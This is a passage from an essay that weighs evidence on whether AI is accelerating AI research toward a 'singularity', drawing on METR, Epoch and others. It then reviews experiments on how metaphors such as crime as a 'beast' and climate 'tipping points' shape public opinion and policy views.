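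His company's later proposals fit that claim badly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan from OpenAI's chief scientist under which AI companies would adopt common limits. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Altman endorsed the idea of common limits in November 2026. The plan assumes that companies can pause, whereas nothing inside a black hole can stop falling. Altman might reply that he meant only that nobody can uninvent the models that already exist. That is true, but it is also true of other inventions, such as the printing press.

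### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

One finite-time singularity came with a date, and the date has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They fitted this curve to the estimates:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

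N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the underlying law in the same form as the growth equation above, with e equal to about 1.

Von Foerster and colleagues justified the formula by arguing that a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive, because people can communicate and form coalitions against nature. More people would produce better technology, which would support more people. For other species, biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle.

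The fit was close, with a typical error of about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. The three also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for University of Illinois alumni, calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". But the paper also made a serious case for birth control. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which at the time would have required cutting the birth rate by about half.

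The press reported the paper's date but not the rest of its argument. Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) two weeks after the paper appeared. More recently, the newspaper El Cronista presented the forecast as a possible end of the world and described the predicted growth as exponential, but exponential growth would not have produced a doomsday date.

The formula held up for a long time. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says it stayed accurate through 1973, and Willms found the population still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year. By 2016 the formula required annual growth of about 9 percent, and the actual rate was a little over 1 percent. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

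One link in the loop failed. Technology kept improving, but people in richer and better-educated societies chose to have fewer children, so more technology no longer meant more people. A population takes a long time to reflect a change in its growth rate, so the total stayed close to the curve for decades after this link had weakened, and in 1994 the total alone still seemed to support the theory.

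Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that AI could restore the loop, because money can buy more machines to do research without waiting for people to be born and grow up. If so, the question for AI is whether every link in the loop will hold, which von Foerster's curve could not predict.

### What METR measured

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct evidence in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at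 least on tasks with clear instructions and answers.

The main measure, an index combining scores from many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI's own help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

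Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A statistical model sets the spacing of points on the index, so "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year, which need not be twice as much of anything else.

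Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, all the extra growth has to come from algorithms, which must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If computing and labour matter equally, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra guessed a tenfold boost, and noted that Anthropic's staff had informally put it at about twelvefold.

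She called the tenfold figure very uncertain, and each step depends on a simple model. Self-reports are weak support, since people are bad judges of their own productivity. Output figures, such as the amount of code merged, are precise but don't measure productivity itself. Anthropic said in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but this is only a lower bound.

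### One jump or a rising curve?

A doubling of pace could be the start of a finite-time singularity. If each point on the index stands for a fixed percentage gain in capability, then in the growth equation, for any e above zero, the time the growth rate takes to double equals the time left after that doubling until capability becomes infinite. If the pace at Anthropic doubled over about a year, the equation would put the singularity about one year later. Cotra likewise wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implied superintelligence within a year.

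But the pace could also have doubled once and stayed at the new rate. In the equation, this would mean a larger k with no change in e, and it would not imply a special date. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued for this reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale practice to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times but for the same reason, and the rate of improvement of the best models available from any company did not increase twice.

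Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. In April its researchers fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that heads for infinity, to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single jump, but thought that the unreleased models in METR's data ruled this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which is a small change compared with the confidence interval and doesn't seem enough to rule out a single jump.

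More time will distinguish a singularity from a single jump. If the curve is heading for a singularity, the pace should double again in about six months, and then again three months after that. If Anthropic had a single jump, its pace should still be about the same in the spring of 2027.

The same question applies to OpenAI's data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, where a perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and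 by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Those were some of the fastest years of AI progress, but loss alone would have suggested that AI had stalled.

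The sudden improvement may also have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power would have taken effect all at once, producing a sudden jump without any feedback. OpenAI's president had similarly described the model released around the time of the break. METR's seven-fold figure fairly describes the data but is weaker evidence of self-improvement than the Anthropic study, which at least tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

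### Is the loop strong enough?

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, the process may not sustain itself. A chain reaction in which each event triggers an average of 0.9 others still dies out, after about ten events in total for each initial one. Similarly, AI could double the speed of AI research, and the loop could still fade without growing supplies of chips, money and staff.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known academic case against a runaway in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that a single slow step can hold back the whole process, and that physical resources run out. He also doubted that improvements in hardware and software turn into intelligence at a constant rate. In several fields, such as computer chess, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

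The computer chip, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, shows that they can get much harder to find without r falling below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings of research effort, and density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density, which corresponds to an r well above 1. No runaway followed because chips do not design themselves. AI software may also have quite different returns.

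Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If each advance takes more work than the last and progress has still doubled, AI must be contributing a great deal. So the dispute is about the size of two quantities, and the general principle cannot settle it.

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the loop's strength works like a multiplication factor, his estimate puts that factor between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would add only 11 to 25 percent to each unit of progress.

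Naam also wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later counts against this, at least for one company. It is much weaker evidence against his main claim, because METR measured the speed of progress, not whether it could continue without more resources. However, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Naam said he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

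Naam later presented evidence of a gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared forecasts extrapolated from test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The forecasts were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figures and 41 times higher than Google's. Task length in the companies was still growing, though more slowly than predicted. These figures are more relevant to a feedback loop than test scores are, because the loop depends on what AI contributes to actual research.

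Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested such a contribution directly with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

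Both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors, but they ruled these ideas out based on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

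Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the result is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about the winter. But it suggests how AI could make research much faster without taking it over. If engineering is half of a project and AI does it instantly, the project takes half as long. Better engineering can't speed it up any further, and the pace then depends on how quickly people can choose questions and recognise dead ends. For a loop to have r above 1, AI would have to do those things too.

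"Chain reaction" is the most useful of the physical terms for this dispute because it draws attention to a factor that researchers can try to estimate. A "singularity" in the mathematical sense requires the feedback to stay strong however capable AI becomes, and no measurement so far comes close to establishing that. AI could still transform the world without a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. A century of progress in five years would be a twentyfold acceleration, which is finite but would still have consequences that governments would have to deal with. The economics blogger Noah Smith published Naam's essay and remained agnostic about its conclusion, but by November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he had come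 to doubt that this was the right argument to be having.

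## Can a metaphor change what people think about a policy?

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change what people think about a policy comes from experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 American university students a short report on Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same, including figures showing that crimes and murders had risen over three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

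The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If readers apply these ideas to crime, calling crime a virus should make them favour social reform, such as better schools and less poverty, and calling it a beast should make them favour more police and harsher sentences.

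The results fitted this prediction. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed mainly enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus, a majority in both groups. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 of them, or 3 percent, marked the metaphor. Most marked the crime figures, which both groups had seen.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then varied only one word in the report, which opened by calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging Addison. In the beast group, 71 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 54 percent in the virus group. In another experiment, they tested whether the words simply brought hunting or medicine to mind. Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without the metaphor. The two groups favoured enforcement almost equally, at 64 and 65 percent,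 so the word seemed to have an effect only when it described crime.

The metaphor's position in the report also mattered. In the next experiment, people chose one subject to look into before advising the city: schools, the economy, the police or prisons. When the metaphor opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, against 22 percent of the virus group. When it came last, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people understand what follows. The report mentioned the city's "vulnerabilities" and its weakened "defense systems", which could suggest an animal attack or an infection, depending on what the reader already had in mind. If they are right, "intelligence explosion" would influence readers more in a headline than in a closing sentence.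 But fewer than 200 people took part in each of these two experiments, so the explanation needs more evidence.

Because people in politics more often choose between proposals than invent their own, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave participants a list of measures against crime and asked which were best. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42 percent of those who read that crime was a beast ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 31 percent of those who read that it was a virus. Some participants were also asked to recall the metaphor by filling in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half could, and those who had forgotten the metaphor were as likely as those who remembered it to have given an answer that matched it.

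Republicans hardly responded to the metaphor. They favoured enforcement more than other participants did, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky suspected that Republicans' views on crime were too settled for a word to change. The two researchers cited an earlier study of carbon charges, in which Republicans supported the charge much more when it was called an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name.

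The list of measures made a large difference to the results. The share of people choosing enforcement was 19 percent in one of the three experiments and 76 percent in another, mainly because the list in the latter also included neighbourhood watch programmes, which the researchers counted as enforcement. This option later became the centre of a dispute.

### Four experiments that found no effect

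In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) criticized these experiments because a difference between the two groups doesn't show which metaphor caused it, or whether either metaphor changed anyone's mind. The rest of the text also reinforced the single metaphorical word by describing the city as if it had a body that could weaken and recover.

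Their four experiments addressed each of these problems. A third group read that crime was a "problem". Some participants in every group read a version without the supporting metaphors, in which Addison had once been "secure" instead of "in good shape". In the first two experiments, one Dutch and one American, participants also ranked the measures before reading the report.

None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest, participants picked their two favourite measures from a list of five. Those who had read about a beast picked an average of 1.05 enforcement measures, compared with 1.09 for those who had read about a virus and 1.10 for those who had read about a problem.

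A null result is weak evidence against an effect if the experiment was too small to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments, with about 250 people each, had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one, of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. They needed at least 967 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they recruited more people for the fourth experiment and analysed data from 1,026. That experiment gives good evidence against an effect of 0.2 but little evidence about one of 0.04, which would take nearly 20,000 people to detect with the same 80 percent chance, even in a simple comparison of two groups.

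The report changed people's opinions whichever version they read. In the American experiment that measured opinions beforehand, the average number of enforcement measures in people's top two rose from 0.75 to 1.15. News of rising crime seems to have mattered much more than the metaphor used to describe it. Some of this shift may come from the method, since people asked twice may think they are supposed to change their answer. The first question was also about large American cities in general, while the second was about a city in trouble.

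### The argument over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the metaphor had an effect but the scoring had hidden it. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement. In 2011, 35 people rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it 37. Ratings of the other four measures hardly changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that public arguments about race and policing in 2013 and 2014 might have changed how people saw neighbourhood watch programmes.

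Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined the comparable part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34.0 percent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 percent of the virus group. The difference reverses if neighbourhood watch is counted as enforcement, to about 54 percent of the beast group and 61 percent of the virus group. The new ratings are a reasonable basis for the change, and better than the old ones because far more people gave them. But the effect is not a firm finding, because it reverses when one option changes category and because they proposed that change only after another team had reported a null result.

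In a further experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky avoided the problem by leaving the option out. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group. They reported this as statistically significant because 54.4 percent of all answers matched the metaphor, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A direct comparison of the two groups is less convincing, because with about 260 people in each, a gap this wide would appear about 8 times in 100 even if the metaphor had no effect.

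Their objection to the "neutral" version is stronger. They had 248 people rate how serious each word made crime seem, on a scale up to 100. "Beast" scored 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" only 58. So "problem" is literal, but it also makes crime seem less serious than the other two words do, and no word may be neutral in the way the comparison requires. Still, an experiment can measure what difference it makes whether a writer on AI chooses "intelligence explosion" or "rapid improvement", even if neither phrase is neutral and the two differ in several ways at once.

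The claimed effect also shrank. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor changed answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, more than the 8 or 9 points that separated people of different parties. In 2015 they put the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and the difference between Republicans and everyone else at 10 to 20. They noted that they had designed the texts to test a single word, not to produce the largest possible effect.

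Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original experiment, in which people wrote their own proposals. They translated the report and gave it to 115 students and graduates. They called the replication successful, but the result depended on leaving out the 26 percent of participants who had proposed reform and enforcement equally. When they included these answers, as the original study had done, the difference was no longer significant. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach.

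Judging by all these experiments, calling crime a beast or a virus probably has a small effect on some people's choices, much smaller than the first study suggested. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

### What 91 studies found

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 studies published between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants in total. It combines the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each study compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not. The overall effect was 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor suggested, which is below the 0.2 usually considered small.

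Brugman and colleagues distinguished two kinds of study. In word-level studies, researchers changed only some metaphorical words, such as "under fire" and "casualties" in a description of the euro crisis. In concept-level studies, the whole message followed the logic of a metaphor, whether or not it used the metaphor's vocabulary. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead and who is catching up, without using the word "race".

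| Type of metaphor | Studies | All outcomes | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 91 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | no clear effect |
| Words only | 55 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 | no clear effect |
| Whole concept | 36 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | no clear effect |

Beliefs here include how important or threatening people think something is. Attitudes include support for a policy, and intentions include plans to vote. The estimate for beliefs is imprecise because only 23 studies measured them, and the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.46. Only ten studies measured intentions, too few to rule out an effect.

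Suppose that half the readers of a plain article support a law and that opinions follow a bell curve. Among readers of a version with metaphorical words, an effect of 0.04 standard deviations would raise support to about 52 percent, a change that a campaign might not notice. An effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 59 percent, which a campaign would welcome.

The gap between the two kinds of study is the most useful finding for AI, but it is easy to misread because a concept-level message usually differs from the plain one in information as well as metaphor. For example, a story that treats an election as a race gives readers poll numbers, while the comparison story may give them the candidates' policies. The effect of 0.22 therefore includes the effect of different information. In an article about AI, replacing "rapid progress" with "explosion" would be a word-level change. An article built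 on the idea of an explosion would also make claims about AI, such as that nobody would get a second try, and readers may find these claims persuasive even without the metaphor.

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a long review co-written by Thibodeau, treats framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. On this view, a reader who becomes more worried after reading an article about an intelligence explosion may have reasonably inferred that the writer, rightly or wrongly, thinks the danger is sudden and hard to stop, rather than fallen for a trick.

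### How far to trust the averages

Concept-level metaphors had about half as much effect on science and education topics, such as climate change, as on other topics (0.11 compared with 0.23). AI policy probably belongs with the science topics, so the lower figure may be the better guide, but it comes from only six studies. Brugman and colleagues made 16 comparisons of this kind, across topics, countries and types of participant. Only this one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many comparisons.

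The true effects may be smaller than the published ones. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and a small study has to find a large effect to reach significance, so published small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones. Two statistical tests found this pattern among the 91 studies. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though the difference could be due to chance. Other checks were more reassuring. One estimated that a single study was missing and that adding it would leave the average at 0.11. Another found no sign that researchers had reworked their data until a result became significant.

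The 91 include Steen and colleagues' four null results but not the 2011 crime experiments, because those had no version without a metaphor. Brugman and colleagues asked how metaphors compare with plain language, and comparing "beast" with "virus" can't show that. The average therefore leaves out the field's most famous positive result, and the two figures measure different things. Two metaphors that pull in opposite directions should produce a wider gap than one metaphor and a literal description.

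*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), an older meta-analysis of studies from before 2000, found a similar average effect but much more variation. The average correlation between using a metaphor and changing attitudes was 0.07, or about 0.14 standard deviations. It rose to 0.42, a large effect, when a message used a single new metaphor near the beginning and described something the audience already knew well. AI metaphors only partly meet these conditions. "Intelligence explosion" is more than sixty years old, though new to many readers, and most readers know little about how companies develop AI. The 0.42 figure also comes from the best combination of several conditions, and the effects of such combinations often shrink when tested on new data.

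Later experiments on other topics have mostly found little or no effect on people's policy views. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) found that describing the pandemic as a war had no overall effect, though some subgroups did respond. *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* (2022) found that a metaphor affected how understandable people thought an argument was, but not whether they agreed with it.

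*Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023) reports two experiments, with 547 and 604 people, that compared war metaphors, disease metaphors and plain warnings about loan fraud. Neither metaphor changed support for policies. People with no experience of such fraud thought it more serious after reading the war version than the plain one, but only when the message was short and contained a single metaphorical word. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, fuller metaphors had more effect. The subgroup result also calls for some caution, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them by chance.

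The fraud result does fit another pattern in the meta-analysis. Changing only the words had an effect of 0.27 on beliefs but 0.03 on attitudes. A metaphor may make a problem seem more serious without making people support any particular solution. Someone who reads about an intelligence explosion might see AI as more dangerous and still have no view on whether governments should license large models. This difference matters for AI because most of the physics metaphors used for it describe how fast or how irreversible a change will be. Unlike "beast" and "virus", "explosion" and "chain reaction" suggest much the same remedies. Climate researchers have run experiments on warnings about tipping points, and these warnings resemble the AI metaphors more closely than the crime metaphors do.

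### One article and years of headlines

An effect of 0.04 is close to nothing for one person reading one article. If you picked one reader of the metaphorical version and one of the plain version at random, the first would be more favourable to the metaphor's conclusion about 51 times in 100. With an effect of 0.22, it would be about 56 times in 100, which is still too close to chance to tell from a person's opinions which version they had read.

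Small effects can still matter across a whole population because, as Brugman and colleagues point out, a few extra votes can decide an election. But the effect would have to last until polling day and change how people vote. Most of the studies they collected measured opinions shortly after a single reading, none measured political behaviour, and the meta-analysis found no clear effect even on what people intended to do.

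People who follow the news about AI may read "singularity", "takeoff" or "explosion" hundreds of times over several years, and the experiments don't test the effect of that repetition. When a study showed people a message more than once, Brugman and colleagues used only the first exposure so that they could compare the study with the others. Multiplying the effect of one reading by the number of readings would give absurd results. If each reading added 0.04 standard deviations, a hundred would add four, enough to move almost everyone to one side of an argument.

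Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested in 2011 how a metaphor's small effect might grow. People who had read that crime was a beast wanted to learn more about police and prisons. If they then read about those subjects, they might find more reasons to favour enforcement, look for more information of the same kind, and come to favour enforcement more strongly. However, participants only chose a subject and never received the information, so the experiment could not show whether it would have strengthened their views or corrected them.

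Other processes would work against growth in a metaphor's effect. Readers forget, and they encounter competing metaphors, such as "explosion" and "gentle singularity." Those who have made up their minds may respond as little as Republicans did to the crime metaphors. A phrase can also stop evoking its image through repeated use, as "tipping point" did in newspapers. To find out which of these processes is strongest, researchers would have to send randomly chosen groups differently worded news for months and survey their opinions repeatedly.

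## Do warnings about thresholds and runaway growth make people see more risk?

Climate scientists have warned about "tipping points" for about twenty years. At a tipping point, a little extra warming can push part of the climate, such as an ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, into a different state, usually because the change has begun to reinforce itself. Of the warnings that researchers have tested, tipping-point warnings are the most similar to "intelligence explosion" and "event horizon", because they also claim that a change will speed up or become irreversible.

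The phrase "tipping point" started in American sociology in the 1950s, where it described white families leaving a neighbourhood once enough Black families had moved in. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made it popular in 2000. *Tipping Points and Climate Change* recounts that in 2005 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a scientific meeting that the world was close to tipping points "beyond which there is no redemption". Newspapers adopted the phrase faster than climate journals did.

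Scientists who adopted the tipping point metaphor hoped to correct the impression that the climate would change only gradually. In 2008 the climate scientist Tim Lenton and his co-authors argued that smooth projections of warming could lull society into "a false sense of security". If they were right, learning about tipping points should make people more worried.

### Two tests in Europe

Researchers in Germany tested this online in the summer of 2020 by randomly assigning 381 people to four groups. One group read that unchanged emissions would cause a constant rise in temperature, and watched a straight line climb across a graph. Another read that warming would pass tipping points and bring abrupt changes, and watched a line that curved upwards. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

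People who had seen the curve understood the message about abrupt change. They rated its likelihood at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, against 4.81 for those who had seen the straight line, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But they did not think climate change was a greater risk, or find it more catastrophic, less controllable or more upsetting. The researchers calculated that their data on overall risk were about 81 times as likely if the four conditions had no effect as if they had some effect.

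Participants had a chance of winning a €50 voucher and could also pledge part of it to an environmental group. People who saw either graph pledged about €7 more than people who read nothing. The shape of the line made no difference, and neither graph group pledged significantly more than the people who read only the general facts.

This result is not conclusive, for several reasons. The participants, most of them women and many of them graduates, already felt very negative about climate change, at 6.3 out of 7 on average, which left little room for a rise. The text named no particular ice sheet or forest and gave no dates. The experiment took place in the first summer of the pandemic, when people had spent months hearing about exponential growth and may already have understood it. With about 95 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard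 deviations.

*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 851 Norwegian adults in autumn 2022. Half read a general text about climate change. The others read a text of the same length about tipping points, covering abrupt change, irreversibility and the chance of one tipping point setting off another. Everyone rated their concern about climate change before and after reading.

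The people who read about tipping points ended up slightly more concerned than the others, by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27). On a standardised measure, the difference shrank to 0.08. Most of the change came from people who went from agreeing that they were concerned to agreeing completely. The warning therefore seems to have strengthened existing concern more than it persuaded people who weren't already concerned.

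The German and Norwegian results are fairly consistent with each other. If the true effect were about 0.1, close to the average for metaphors in political messages, the German experiment would probably not detect it and the Norwegian one would only just detect it.

Nadeau and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because most participants knew so little about climate tipping points. Before reading anything, only 13 percent could give a correct example or feature of one, and 52 percent said they knew little or nothing about them. Of the 153 people who tried to give an example, 46 mentioned that the change would be hard to reverse, and only 8 mentioned that it would accelerate. They suggest that people may worry more about permanent loss than about speed, though they did not design the survey to test this. If they are right, "event horizon", used to mean a point of no return, should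 frighten people more than "takeoff" or "explosion", which mainly describe speed.

### Cliffs, minefields and giving up

Some climate scientists worry that alarming metaphors convince people that catastrophe is certain. People who believe this have no more reason to act than people who deny that there is a problem. Campaigners call this form of fatalism "doomism".

*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) describes a test by two linguists at the University of British Columbia, who compared two metaphors for climate change, a cliff edge and a minefield. At a cliff edge, a person is either safe or falling, whereas a minefield becomes more dangerous the further someone walks into it. Among the AI metaphors, "event horizon" works like the cliff edge.

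The researchers recruited 1,542 Americans, nearly all of whom believed in climate change, and analysed answers from the 1,201 who passed the checks, which included a question about the text. Each person read a short newspaper-style article. Four versions used one of the metaphors in the headline, the first sentence and the last. Two of these described people acting, with "we" driving the earth towards the cliff but also cutting emissions and saving energy. The other two left people out. A fifth version called climate change an "issue" and mixed sentences with and without people acting. Participants then rated how urgent action was, how likely the United States was to avoid the worst, and how much their own actions could help.

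The metaphors changed neither participants' sense of urgency nor their belief in the value of their own actions, though urgency had little room to rise because 96 percent of participants gave it a high score. An estimated 66 percent of those who read about an "issue" were pessimistic about avoiding the worst, compared with 59 percent for the cliff and 58 percent for the minefield. Only the minefield differed significantly from "issue", and the two metaphors did not differ significantly from each other.

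According to the abstract, both metaphors made success seem more feasible, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. When the researchers compared each version separately with the "issue" text, only the two that showed people acting made readers more hopeful. No version without a metaphor showed people acting throughout, so the improvement may have come entirely from reading about people taking action. Still, the experiment detected no increase in fatalism from the cliff edge, and the German experiment found no loss of confidence in what people could do individually or together.

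Surveys give a little more support to the fear that such warnings make people fatalistic. Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, asked 1,773 British people how effectively humanity would respond. For climate change in general, 28.8 percent expected an effective response, but only 20.0 percent did for tipping points. The share expecting an ineffective response rose only from 46.1 to 49.2 percent, so much of the difference came from people who were unsure. Respondents may also have reasonably judged that tipping points are the harder problem. Despite these doubts, majorities supported all six kinds of response that Bellamy listed, from energy efficiency (82.8 percent) to reflecting sunlight away from the earth (56.2 percent).

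Bellamy also describes an earlier survey of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, in which the idea of tipping points evoked a strong narrative of helplessness and social collapse. In the other earlier study Bellamy describes, 404 cinema-goers watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which an ocean current shuts down and the northern hemisphere freezes. Afterwards they were more concerned about climate change but thought abrupt change less likely than before. Showing a risk as spectacle can perhaps make it seem fictional, as films about killer robots may have done for AI.

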